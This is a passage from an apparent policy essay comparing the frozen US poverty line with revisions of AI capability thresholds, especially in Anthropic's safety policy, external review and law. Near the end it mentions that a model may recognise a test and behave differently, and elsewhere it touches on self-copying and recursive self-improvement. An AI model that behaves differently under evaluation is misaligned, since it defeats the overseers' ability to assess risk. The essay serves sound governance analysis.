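Still, the error lasted about five years. The official measure is less prone to such mistakes because its thresholds change only with a price index. An AI test depends on much more software, and an error too small to matter in a national count could determine whether a model needs safeguards. A developer that corrects its testing code should retest the models that came close to the cut-off and publish any changed classifications.

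### The World Bank's published method

The World Bank raised its line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3.00 per person a day in June 2025, using a method that was already public. It collects the national poverty lines of low-income countries, converts them into dollars of equal purchasing power, and takes the median. It can repeat the calculation when better price data or new national lines become available.

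The estimated number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose by about 125 million, to 838 million, and would have risen further without new survey data from India. Most of the increase in the line came from higher national lines. US prices rose only about 11 percent between 2017 and 2021, the two price years, which alone would have raised the line from $2.15 to about $2.38.

The rule made this easier because officials did not have to choose and defend an increase, as the Social Security Administration had to in 1968. They still had to decide which countries and national lines to include, but critics can check those choices. The Bank also had an advantage that has little to do with its method, since no family gains or loses a benefit by crossing the $3.00 line.

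### A revision procedure for AI thresholds

No formula converts new evidence about AI into a new capability threshold, so people have to make the revisions. Four rules would make these revisions harder to avoid or abuse:

1. **Dated review.** The developer publishes the date of the next review with the threshold, for example six months ahead. If it misses the date, it treats every new model as having crossed until the review is complete.
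2. **Early-warning margin.** A review also starts when a model comes within a stated distance of the cut-off.
3. **Emergency route.** If someone finds a serious fault, the developer can tighten the threshold at once, but the change lapses after 90 days unless a review confirms it. A change that loosens the threshold waits for a review.
4. **Bridging.** The developer applies the old and new versions to the same models and publishes both results before the new version takes effect.

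The penalty in the first rule matters because the Office of Management and Budget could ignore the ten-year schedule of 1973 without consequence. The third rule treats tightening and loosening differently because a developer gains from loosening and a mistaken release may be irreversible. The drawback is that if a test wrongly flags a harmless model, people who would benefit from that model may have to wait several months.

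The early-warning margin should be wide enough for a review to finish before a model reaches the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 80 points, the best scores rise by 4 points a month, a review takes three months, and the measurement error is 3 points:

80 − (4 × 3) − 3 = 65

The review should start when a model scores 65. If progress doubles to 8 points a month, it should start at 53.

A related rule in Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as extra computation. In the company's example of normal progress, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so the buffer would last about ten months (log 6 ÷ log 9 = 0.82 years). If effective compute grew ninefold every six months, the buffer would last about five months.

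Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to show how large the buffer should be. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. That is a good reason to distrust an exact buffer when safeguards depend on it. A margin that only starts a review can be rougher, because a false alarm takes some staff time but does not delay a release.

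### Three models under two thresholds

Suppose a developer has a biology exam with a cut-off of 80 percent. The exam has become too easy, so the developer replaces it with a harder test of practical laboratory problems and sets the new cut-off at 40 percent. It gives both tests to three models:

| Model | Old exam | New test | Crosses old cut-off of 80? | Crosses new cut-off of 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
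| A | 74% | 22% | No | No |
| B | 86% | 31% | Yes | No |
| C | 91% | 55% | Yes | Yes |

The full table shows that B would no longer need safeguards after the revision. If the developer published only the result for C, its latest model, the revision would seem to change nothing.

The developer released B from safeguards because it set the new cut-off at 40 percent and B scored 31 percent. The new test did not require this, since any cut-off above 22 percent and up to 31 percent would have kept all three models in their old classifications. Choosing a cut-off in that range would have been the equivalent of benchmarking to the old poverty rate.

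The choice may still be right. Perhaps people who use B fail at the same laboratory steps as people who use a search engine, and the old exam overstated the danger. But the developer now has to show this, and cannot simply say that it has adopted a better test.

Three models are too few to show exactly where the matching cut-off lies, and a model built after the revision might do unusually well on one of the tests. The developer should therefore include every model it can still run, especially those near either cut-off. It should also keep older models available for this purpose, which costs far less than retraining them.

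### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's current policy already contains parts of such a procedure. The company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog. It also posted a redline, a copy with every change marked, for four of its seven revisions up to May 2026. The other three include the rewrites of October 2024 and February 2026, which changed so much that a redline would have been hard to use. A bridge would help most in those cases, because it would let readers compare the results of two versions whose texts are hard to compare.

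The changelog explains changes in prose, so readers can disagree about how much has changed. Anthropic described the April 2026 revision as "mostly clarificatory" but noted "some substantive changes" in the new definition of automated research. A list of models that the old and new definitions would classify differently would have been more informative, even if it were empty.

The July 2026 entry comes closer to linking the April and July wordings, because it explains how the rule treats steady progress that would have slowed without AI. The example helps readers understand the rule, but it is hypothetical. Anthropic could have added how its actual models fared under both wordings.

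The company must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as they were no more than 30 days earlier. It must produce a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These deadlines cover models and safeguards, but the policy sets no date for reviewing the thresholds. In March 2025, Anthropic had promised to reconsider all of them whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards.

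Each Risk Report must list noteworthy changes in the company's safeguards since the last one, which gives readers a running record of known problems. Anthropic made a useful start on such a record in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the short deadline had led to rushed work. Because Anthropic disclosed the lapse along with the new rule, readers can judge whether the change was sensible or convenient. Williams and Freund point out that Risk Reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

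### Whether a parallel measure protects the old one

Publishing two measures can make it easier to keep using the worse one. Officials can answer critics of the official poverty line by pointing to the SPM, while still basing programmes on the official line. Fifteen years after the SPM first appeared, the Department of Health and Human Services stated in the Federal Register (2026) that the poverty guidelines still come from the official thresholds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that the SPM "is not designed to replace" the official measure.

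However, the official measure had already remained in place after the proposals of 1968, 1973 and 1995, when no alternative was published regularly. The SPM may have reduced the pressure for change since 2011, but there is little sign that it prevented a replacement that would otherwise have happened. It has also given researchers a long record of how the two measures differ, which anyone proposing a replacement would need.

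Officials also knew of a way to make the change less disruptive. In a June 1998 memo to the White House working group on poverty measurement, the economist Rebecca Blank explained that programmes mostly test applicants on something close to cash income, while the proposed thresholds assumed a fuller count of resources. The government could convert the new thresholds into cash terms before using them to decide eligibility. If it had also set the new measure to give the same poverty rate as the old one, the guidelines would have stayed close to their existing level. Some groups would still have gained and others lost, but the cost to programmes was a weaker reason for keeping the old measure than it seemed.

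When a developer revises an AI threshold, any overlap between the old and new versions should have an end date, and the developer should say in advance which version applies until then. If the developer can choose, it will be tempted to use whichever version its newest model has not crossed. A safer rule is to apply both versions for perhaps six months, requiring safeguards if a model crosses either one, and then apply only the new version.

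In the example, B would keep its safeguards during those six months, and outsiders would have time to challenge the new cut-off of 40 percent. The developer would pay for some precautions that may prove unnecessary. If the overlap lasted much longer, that cost could discourage the developer from replacing a test known to be out of date.

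## Who sets a threshold and who checks it

Using a threshold involves four separate roles: defining it, measuring against it, deciding what follows, and reviewing that decision. In the example of the two biology tests, someone chose the new cut-off of 40 percent, someone gave model B the test, and someone decided that B could do without safeguards. Someone else could then have checked whether those choices were sound. Problems can arise when one organisation holds too many of these roles, as an AI developer often does, or when nobody holds one of them, as happened with the poverty line.

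### Merriam's memo of July 1968

The Social Security Administration defined the poverty line from 1963 to 1968 without anyone having assigned it the job. It wanted the figures for its own research, so it bought tabulations from the Census Bureau every year, published the results and gave more detail to anyone who asked. In July 1968 the Budget Bureau blocked the agency's revision and announced a task force. A week later Ida Merriam, the agency's head of research, wrote a memo asking who was now responsible for the line. Fisher reports her objections to four candidates:

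- The Office of Economic Opportunity used the line to run programmes, so it should not also control it.
- The Census Bureau did not do the kind of analytic research that the job required.
- The Bureau of Labor Statistics had its own way of drawing up family budgets.
- The Council of Economic Advisers could not take on a permanent task of this kind.

Merriam was not neutral, since ruling out the other agencies left her own. But her objection to the Office of Economic Opportunity was sound. That office had just helped to stop a revision that its own representative had accepted, probably in part because of the effect on its programmes.

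The government assigned the Census Bureau to publish poverty statistics but made no agency responsible for maintaining or researching the definition, so each later review needed a new committee. In 1971 officials considered appointing a policy committee that could initiate changes, but never appointed one. Many of the people who conducted the 1973 review had worked on poverty statistics for years and knew why the measure was designed as it was. By the end of the decade, a number of them had left the government.

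In 1990, Congress still had not settled which agency was responsible for the poverty measure. The House wanted to give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $600,000 to commission a study from the National Academy of Sciences, while a Senate committee thought the job belonged to the Census Bureau. The House won, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics then transferred the money to the Census Bureau, which signed the contract in February 1992.

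A clear owner for the poverty line might not have been enough. In 1968 the Social Security Administration owned the line in practice and had a revision ready, but the Budget Bureau could overrule the agency. The Supplemental Poverty Measure is more encouraging because the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau share responsibility for it and have revised its method several times. Their job is easier, though, because the main benefit programmes do not use that measure to decide who qualifies.

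### Who may redefine poverty?

In 1984 the Census Bureau chose a panel of eight economists to recommend how to value non-cash benefits and how to include them in the official poverty estimates. The Office of Management and Budget had agreed to the members. Its director, David Stockman, had already argued publicly for the valuation method that gave the highest figures, so an office that wanted a particular answer had a say in who would give the advice.

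In addition to the lawsuit over the panel's closed meeting, the Bureau received a letter of concern from the chairmen of several House committees. It maintained that the federal law on open advisory meetings did not apply to the panel, but it cancelled the meeting, and the panel never met. The economists might have given excellent advice, but people who disliked the result would have had good reason to distrust it, because the meeting was to be closed and an interested office had approved the members.

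The Bureau's 1985 conference was much more open. It brought together 115 people, including 40 from universities and research organisations and 16 from public interest groups and other private organisations. Critics got a hearing, but the participants had no authority to decide. The Bureau did not ask them for recommendations, and the official definition stayed the same.

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana has since tried to settle a similar question by law. The Census Project's *Poverty Statistics Enhancement Act* describes his bill, S. 3756, which would give the Census Bureau one year to produce a third poverty measure. The measure would be based on the Congressional Budget Office's analysis of household income and would account for earnings, government benefits and taxes. Kennedy argued in February 2026 that only 1 percent of Americans are at or below the poverty line once benefits are counted.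 The bill had no cosponsors and was awaiting action in a Senate committee.

Congress is entitled to decide what the government measures, and it does so in public. The bill would also keep the two existing measures, so readers could compare all three. But Kennedy announced the result together with the method, which makes it harder to persuade opponents that the method came first. His figure also appears to come from comparing a fuller count of income with the existing line, the mismatch that a federal subcommittee warned against in 1973. If Congress wrote this mismatch into law, statisticians could not correct it without another law.

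### The four roles inside an AI company

The table compares the poverty line with Anthropic's thresholds under its current policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the outside body that oversees the company.

| Role | Official poverty line | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Define | The Office of Management and Budget, by directive | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Trust |
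| Measure | The Census Bureau | The company's own experts |
| Decide | Each programme, using the poverty guidelines | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Review | Occasional committees and expert panels | Colleagues, the board and the Trust; outsiders in some cases |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. This officer proposes changes to it, interprets it, and approves decisions about models. Combining these jobs is useful in practice because the person who applies a rule is often the first to notice that it doesn't work. But by Merriam's test, a developer should not control its own thresholds, just as the Office of Economic Opportunity should not have controlled the poverty line.

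In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to cover only models that can stand in for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company concedes in its August Risk Report that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may be better, but the same company wrote it, assessed its own models against it and accepted the assessment.

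The Trust could have asked for an outside review of that report but had not. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would at least ask for one next time.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI separates the roles somewhat more. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leaders then decide, though they can also decide without the group. A board committee can review their decision, and the board can reverse it. This arrangement may catch mistakes, but because everyone involved belongs to OpenAI or its board, it offers less protection against a mistake that would benefit the whole company.

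### What Anthropic requires of outside reviewers

Anthropic sets fairly strict conditions for who may review its Risk Reports. Reviewers must know how to test for dangerous capabilities and how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on AI companies for its revenue and reputation. The individuals who do the work and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

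A reviewer sees the report with only the redactions the law requires. Several reviewers may split the report, provided that at least one sees each part. They then publish their views on whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree, and whether the company was right to withhold material from the public. They may not reveal confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review.

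The conditions for requiring a review are much weaker. Unless the Trust requests one, a Risk Report needs an outside review only if it covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions for themselves. If Anthropic concludes that no model has crossed the threshold, the policy does not require a review without a request from the Trust, however much the company has withheld. Yet outsiders most need to check that conclusion, because it usually places fewer demands on the company.

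It is unclear whether this automatic requirement now applies. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 based on models it expected to have. The rule depends on the models that a report covers, so Anthropic could have met the threshold for its investors without triggering an outside review.

The timing also limits what an outside review can achieve. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then send it to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week after that and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic hopes that the outside review will eventually be finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

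About once a year, another organisation separately checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy. It does not check whether the decisions were right. A company could pass by holding every required meeting and publishing every required document, even if it seriously underestimated what a model can do.

### METR's review of the February 2026 report

Anthropic's February report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed but found that the report's evidence did not establish this conclusion.

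Anthropic gave a small team at METR material that the public could not see: an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of research, and the questions from the staff survey on which the company had mainly relied. From an earlier review, the team also had five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The survey was weaker than the published summary suggested. On its main question, whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40 percent, the survey would have recorded 16 answers of "unlikely", even though a 40 percent chance is far from reassuring. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 percent" or letting people give any probability.

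The wording may also have nudged people towards low answers, because one table asked about abilities that a human researcher would have and "that we don't expect to see" in the model. METR considered this a minor problem, as it did the small sample and Anthropic's decision to follow up only with people whose answers implied more risk.

Anthropic had also miscounted. It reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five people it contacted again never answered that question directly. The company had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different". The correct count was 15 people who thought it unlikely that the model met the threshold and one missing answer. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

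Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, the risk was low. METR's broadest objection was that a model could still speed up progress enormously if it carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction. This objection concerns how Anthropic defined the danger, so a reviewer who checked only the test results could not have raised it.

METR accepted the conclusion largely because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had done so. Evidence from those months of use could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

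The review had other limits. The team saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees and did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. METR took more than seven weeks to review one section, from the start of its formal review on March 6 to the delivery of the final versions on April 27. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It removed nothing and let METR publish its criticism, but readers would have less reason to worry about future reviews if the company had no veto. METR wants to limit the company's control to removing sensitive information, which is close to what Anthropic's policy now promises.

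### Outside checks at other companies

METR could question Anthropic's definition of the danger because it examined the reasoning behind the threshold. Few companies commit to letting outsiders do that. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0 to 100 percent. One criterion is whether outsiders validate the company's risk models, which describe how an ability could lead to harm.

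Anthropic stood out on this criterion, but only for a passage about security. It expected auditors of its protections against theft to check its assumptions about who might attack and how. It made no similar promise for the main dangers, such as biological weapons. An auditor who can't see the reasoning behind a cut-off can confirm that a model scored 35 percent on a test with a cut-off of 40, but not that 40 was a sensible choice.

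No company scored above 25 percent on letting outsiders vet its testing methods, and all 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90 percent on external audits because it promises one every year. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, a small example of how hard it is to find independent experts in a new field.

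The scores cover only written promises, so a company with careful private practices could score badly. They also cover Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025. The current version would probably score better on interference because it gives reviewers freedom to publish.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much fuller system. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and would choose their own criteria instead of accepting the company's. Their findings would expire when an important assumption stopped being true. There would be four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out that the company was seriously deceiving them, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

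Even in an audit of this kind, an auditor chosen and paid by the company may go easy on it to win the contract again. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want a body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the one for auditors of listed companies in the US. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain from more auditing, but the problem they describe is familiar from financial accounting.

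### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice both leave developers to define their own thresholds, but differ more in what they require once those thresholds are set.

| | California, Senate Bill 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | The developer describes the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk | The developer defines measurable tiers of risk |
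| Following | It must comply with its own framework | It must carry out the framework it gives to the EU's AI Office |
| Changing | It reviews the framework every year and publishes its reasons within 30 days of a material change | It records what changed and why, and sends the new version to the AI Office |
| Outside checks | It explains how it uses outside assessors | It uses independent evaluators, with some exceptions |

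Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code or in another way. In California, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

Punishing companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vague ones, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for how precise the rules must be. Suppose one developer promises to act when people with its model score at least 1.7 times as high as people without it, and another promises to act when the model helps "significantly". If both measure 1.8 and do nothing, only the first has clearly broken its promise.

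California requires an AI developer that changes a threshold to publish its reasons within 30 days. A similar rule would have improved the record of the poverty line, where nobody wrote down why the price index changed. But the developer can loosen a threshold before publishing its reasons, and it does not have to show which of its models the old and new versions would classify differently.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's law. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, though the office will not set the thresholds. The office is a permanent body that could build up expertise, which the poverty line lacked after 1969.

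The federal government has challenged the states' authority without replacing their rules. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge, and a Justice Department task force created the next month to challenge them. The U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which is only a discussion draft, includes provisions on transparency and independent verification.

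Federal checks so far are voluntary. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order signed in June lets the government examine the national security risks of advanced models for up to a month before their release, if the developer agrees. In September a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, asked President Trump to release the confidential framework for these examinations. Some secrecy about weapons tests is necessary, but if the standards are secret too, the public cannot tell whether a model passed a demanding examination or an easy one. The Census Bureau faced a similar objection to its closed meeting in 1984, although that meeting involved no weapons secrets.

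The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, may lead to more outside checking. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force in charge of it adopted its charter in October. On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines:

- By December 31, 2026, the companies form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.
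- By January 31, 2027, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also set a January date for reviews by their boards. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

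The companies are thus scheduled to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Starting early gives the auditors time to learn how each company works. It also means the companies may choose auditors and agree on the scope of their work before anyone has settled the standards.

### Developer, independent body or legislature

Merriam's objections to the four agencies imply that the owner of a threshold should not run anything that depends on it, should be able to do the research, should have no competing method to defend, and should be permanent. None of the three possible owners of an AI threshold meets all four conditions today.

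| Owner | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Risk of freezing a bad number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Highest; it has the models and the data | Weeks | Lowest | Low, but it can also drop a good number |
| Independent body | High, if it has access | Months | Depends on who pays it and who can block its findings | Moderate |
| Legislature | Low; it relies on advisers | Years | High, though companies lobby it | Highest |

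Developers should keep some of the work of setting and checking thresholds. They learn about new abilities first, and they can rewrite a faulty test faster than an outside body can. But that speed also let Anthropic reword two thresholds shortly before assessing its models against them.

A legislature can set a number that a company cannot change, but perhaps nobody else can change it either. Congress kept a fixed income limit of $2,000 in its formula for education grants until 1974, and the compute cut-offs in today's AI laws could go out of date much faster. Legislators can reduce this risk by writing a procedure into law instead of a number. The 1981 law on the poverty guidelines requires them to be updated for prices every year, without listing the dollar amounts. An AI law could require every threshold to have a review date, a published derivation and an outside owner.

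The owner of a threshold would ideally be an independent body with guaranteed funding and a legal right to see the evidence. It would define the threshold and approve any changes. Developers would run most of the tests, because they have the models, and the body would repeat some of those tests. The developer would decide whether to release a model, within the limits set by the threshold, and a separate auditor would review that decision. The auditor would be separate because a body that audited results against its own threshold might be slow to admit that the threshold was wrong.

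The main objection is that no such body is ready. METR has the expertise, but it needed seven weeks for one section of one company's report and depended on that company for access. A new agency would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and a government that disliked its thresholds could cut its budget or overrule it, as the Budget Bureau overruled the Social Security Administration. Requiring the government to publish its reasons would make either step harder to take quietly but would not prevent it.

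For now, developers will probably keep defining their own thresholds. The most useful early change would be to require outside approval before a developer loosens one. This would need far fewer staff than reviewing every model, and it would cover the decisions in which the developer's own interest is strongest. Developers could still tighten a threshold immediately. But a developer might present a loosening as a clarification, so the outside reviewer would need to see every change and decide whether it loosens the threshold.

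## How far the comparison holds

Outside approval for loosening a threshold, dated reviews and published derivations would all cost AI developers something. The case for them leans heavily on the history of one American statistic. It runs as follows:

1. A cut-off with consequences gains users.
2. Users who would bear the cost of changing it resist the change.
3. AI thresholds give people the same incentives.
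4. Developers and governments should therefore fix the rules for revising a threshold before it first requires anyone to do anything.

### Testing the argument

The poverty line gained users. The Office of Management and Budget's 1978 directive, quoted in *Poverty Measurement Studies and Alternative Measures*, calls the thresholds "rough statistical measures", yet Congress was already using them to distribute education grants. But a cut-off doesn't gain users automatically. Fisher notes that Orshansky's higher set of thresholds, which the government did not adopt, got relatively little use.

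Investors are now among the users of the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's safety policy. Zinner compares three versions of a paragraph in the company's share prospectus. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and on November 10 it declared the threshold met. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, so the main public notice was in the prospectus, which is written for people deciding whether to buy shares.

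Users of a cut-off resist whichever option burdens them more, and sometimes that is leaving it alone. As incomes rose, families moved above the frozen poverty line, so leaving the line alone kept the count of poor people down. AI models become more capable, so if a developer leaves a threshold alone, more of its models cross it and need safeguards. The wish to avoid burdens therefore helped to freeze the poverty line, but it encourages AI developers to rewrite their thresholds.

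AI thresholds create incentives similar to those the poverty line created, but they won't necessarily lead to the same result. A developer has reason to resist a stricter threshold, as agencies resisted a higher poverty line, and also to seek a looser one.

Fixing the rules in advance helps with part of the problem. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a limit on risk prevents "motivated reasoning" about how much risk is acceptable, because the company must choose the limit before it sees the risk estimate. They also warn that such a limit gives the company an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A rule about revising the cut-off would not stop this, so outsiders would also need access to the measurements.

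A developer can also revise its revision rules. Anthropic once committed to defining the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so that the next threshold would be settled before it applied. It dropped this commitment in March 2025, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and that the commitment would add unnecessary complexity. The reason is sensible, but the episode shows that a rule made in advance constrains a developer less the more easily the developer can change it. The argument therefore also has to assume that someone other than the developer can enforce the revision rules.

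### Two revisions in sixty years and eight in three

The difference in how often the two are revised is a serious objection to the whole comparison. The government has revised the definition of the official poverty line twice since 1965, in 1969 and 1981. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. If AI thresholds are too easy to change, the history of a poverty line that was too hard to change may be a poor guide to them.

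The two counts measure slightly different things. Anthropic's count covers revisions to a whole document, and two of the eight did not change the capability thresholds. One, in May 2025, concerned which employees the security standard had to stop, and the other, in late April 2026, concerned outside reviews. The other six each changed at least one threshold. The poverty count leaves out annual price updates and the unrecorded switch of price index around 1980. But six changes in under three years is far more than two in about sixty years.

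One explanation is that Anthropic was learning. Its first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which leads to more tests and faster preparation but does not automatically require the safeguards. It said it had originally wanted "to establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". In the same revision it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research, and five months later it added one for helping state weapons programmes. Anthropic would have had little reason to add thresholds if it were only looking for ways to avoid safeguards.

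The later changes are harder to interpret. Anthropic rewrote its research threshold in April and July 2026, when its models were getting close to it. A company learns most about flaws in a threshold's wording at that point, but it also has the most to gain from changing it, so the timing fits a correction and a self-interested change equally well.

Age alone does not explain the difference, though AI thresholds may still be too new to have many outside users. The poverty line became difficult to change very early. The Budget Bureau blocked the first attempt to raise it in July 1968, about 38 months after the Office of Economic Opportunity adopted it, and Anthropic's policy is now slightly older than that. The kind of users may explain the difference. By 1968 a federal agency was using the poverty line to run programmes, and no outside organisation depends on Anthropic's thresholds in quite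 that way.

The best explanation is that Anthropic writes the rules it has to follow. In 1968 the Social Security Administration also had new information, but it needed the Budget Bureau's consent to change the poverty line, whereas Anthropic needs only the approval of its own board. Anthropic may have learned things that gave it good reasons for many of the revisions, but it did not have to convince any outsider before making them.

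Outsiders often cannot check them afterwards either. In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research, METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, but the public still cannot judge much of the evidence about how close the company was to a threshold it had recently rewritten.

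Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Anthropic has so far not changed its research threshold. Three weeks after declaring it met, the company listed no new version of its policy. This is only modest evidence against his prediction, because three weeks is a short time and Anthropic had already reduced the commitments that crossing the threshold would trigger.

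### If thresholds become law

Thresholds that are easy to change now could become hard to change if legislators adopt them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that might lead to this. The law would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on the speed of AI development, and measures to pace the most advanced AI. The speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little or no human help.

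To enforce a speed limit, officials would need a definition of speed, and Anthropic has had trouble writing one. Its February 2026 definition was ambiguous, and the company corrected it after 37 days. If Congress had put that definition into a statute, it would have had to amend the law to correct it, unless it had let an agency define the term.

The law can make thresholds binding without fixing them. California and the European Union require developers to follow frameworks that the developers can still change, which makes entrenchment unlikely but leaves the problem of self-serving revisions. A law that fixed the wording or the number would prevent those revisions but make entrenchment likely. AI thresholds could therefore have both problems, changing too easily while they are voluntary and then staying fixed at whatever wording legislators copy.

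When the poverty line became official in 1969, nobody specified who was responsible for it or when it would next be reviewed. The best time to settle both for a threshold is in the law that adopts it, before companies and agencies have built their plans around it.

### Where AI thresholds differ

The Census Bureau uses the poverty line to count people, while an AI threshold triggers a precaution, so the case for keeping an AI threshold fixed is weaker. A constant measure is useful for following a trend, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a threshold that is right today. The developer can keep running an old test to show the trend without using it to choose safeguards. The difference is smaller for the poverty guidelines, which some federal programs use to decide who is eligible. In every case, there should be a record of how the cut-off was derived.

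Mistakes about AI may also be irreversible. A family that a programme wrongly turns away can apply again, though a child who misses medical treatment in the meantime may suffer lasting harm. If someone steals a dangerous model's weights and posts them online, correcting the threshold later cannot retrieve every copy.

The size of the possible harm affects how sure a developer should be before it acts. Suppose an unnecessary delay costs $2 billion, a missed crossing causes $200 billion of damage, and the safeguards would prevent all of that damage. The developer should act if the probability that its model has crossed the threshold is higher than:

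2 ÷ (2 + 200) = about 1 percent

If both mistakes would do equal harm, the developer should act only above 50 percent. The figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the damage, but the developer doesn't need a precise one to see that it should act well before it is sure. Real delays can be fairly short. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported in November that the company was using the time to develop new protections and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

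Irreversibility strengthens the case for a margin for error and for making a threshold easier to tighten than to loosen.

The comparison also suggests using more than one cut-off. Koessler and colleagues cite British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Because the two figures are far apart, a small error in an estimate is less likely to turn a clear approval into a clear refusal. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

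The third difference is that AI models change within months. The ten-year reviews that officials proposed for the poverty line would be far too slow for capability thresholds, and frequent revisions are not in themselves a sign of bad faith. This weakens the advice to make revisions rare, but it strengthens the case for bridging, because readers who see several versions in a year have a greater need to know how each one classifies the same models.

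Frequent revision also makes outside approval harder to arrange. Anthropic's eight revisions came about 18 weeks apart on average, which would leave time for a seven-week review, the time METR spent on one section of a report. But the last four came within 19 weeks, or less than five weeks apart on average. An outside body would have had to work faster, or Anthropic would have had to combine its less urgent changes.

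Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a family's income does not change because the Census Bureau asks about it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that this is more common than the company believes. That possibility strengthens the case for a margin for error and for evidence from ordinary use.

### Arsenic in drinking water

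The poverty line might have been unusually hard to change because poverty is so political. One way to check this is to compare it with the US limit on arsenic in drinking water, where the harm is physical and scientists can measure the dose.

- **1942:** The Public Health Service sets a limit of 50 micrograms per litre. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopts the same figure in 1975.
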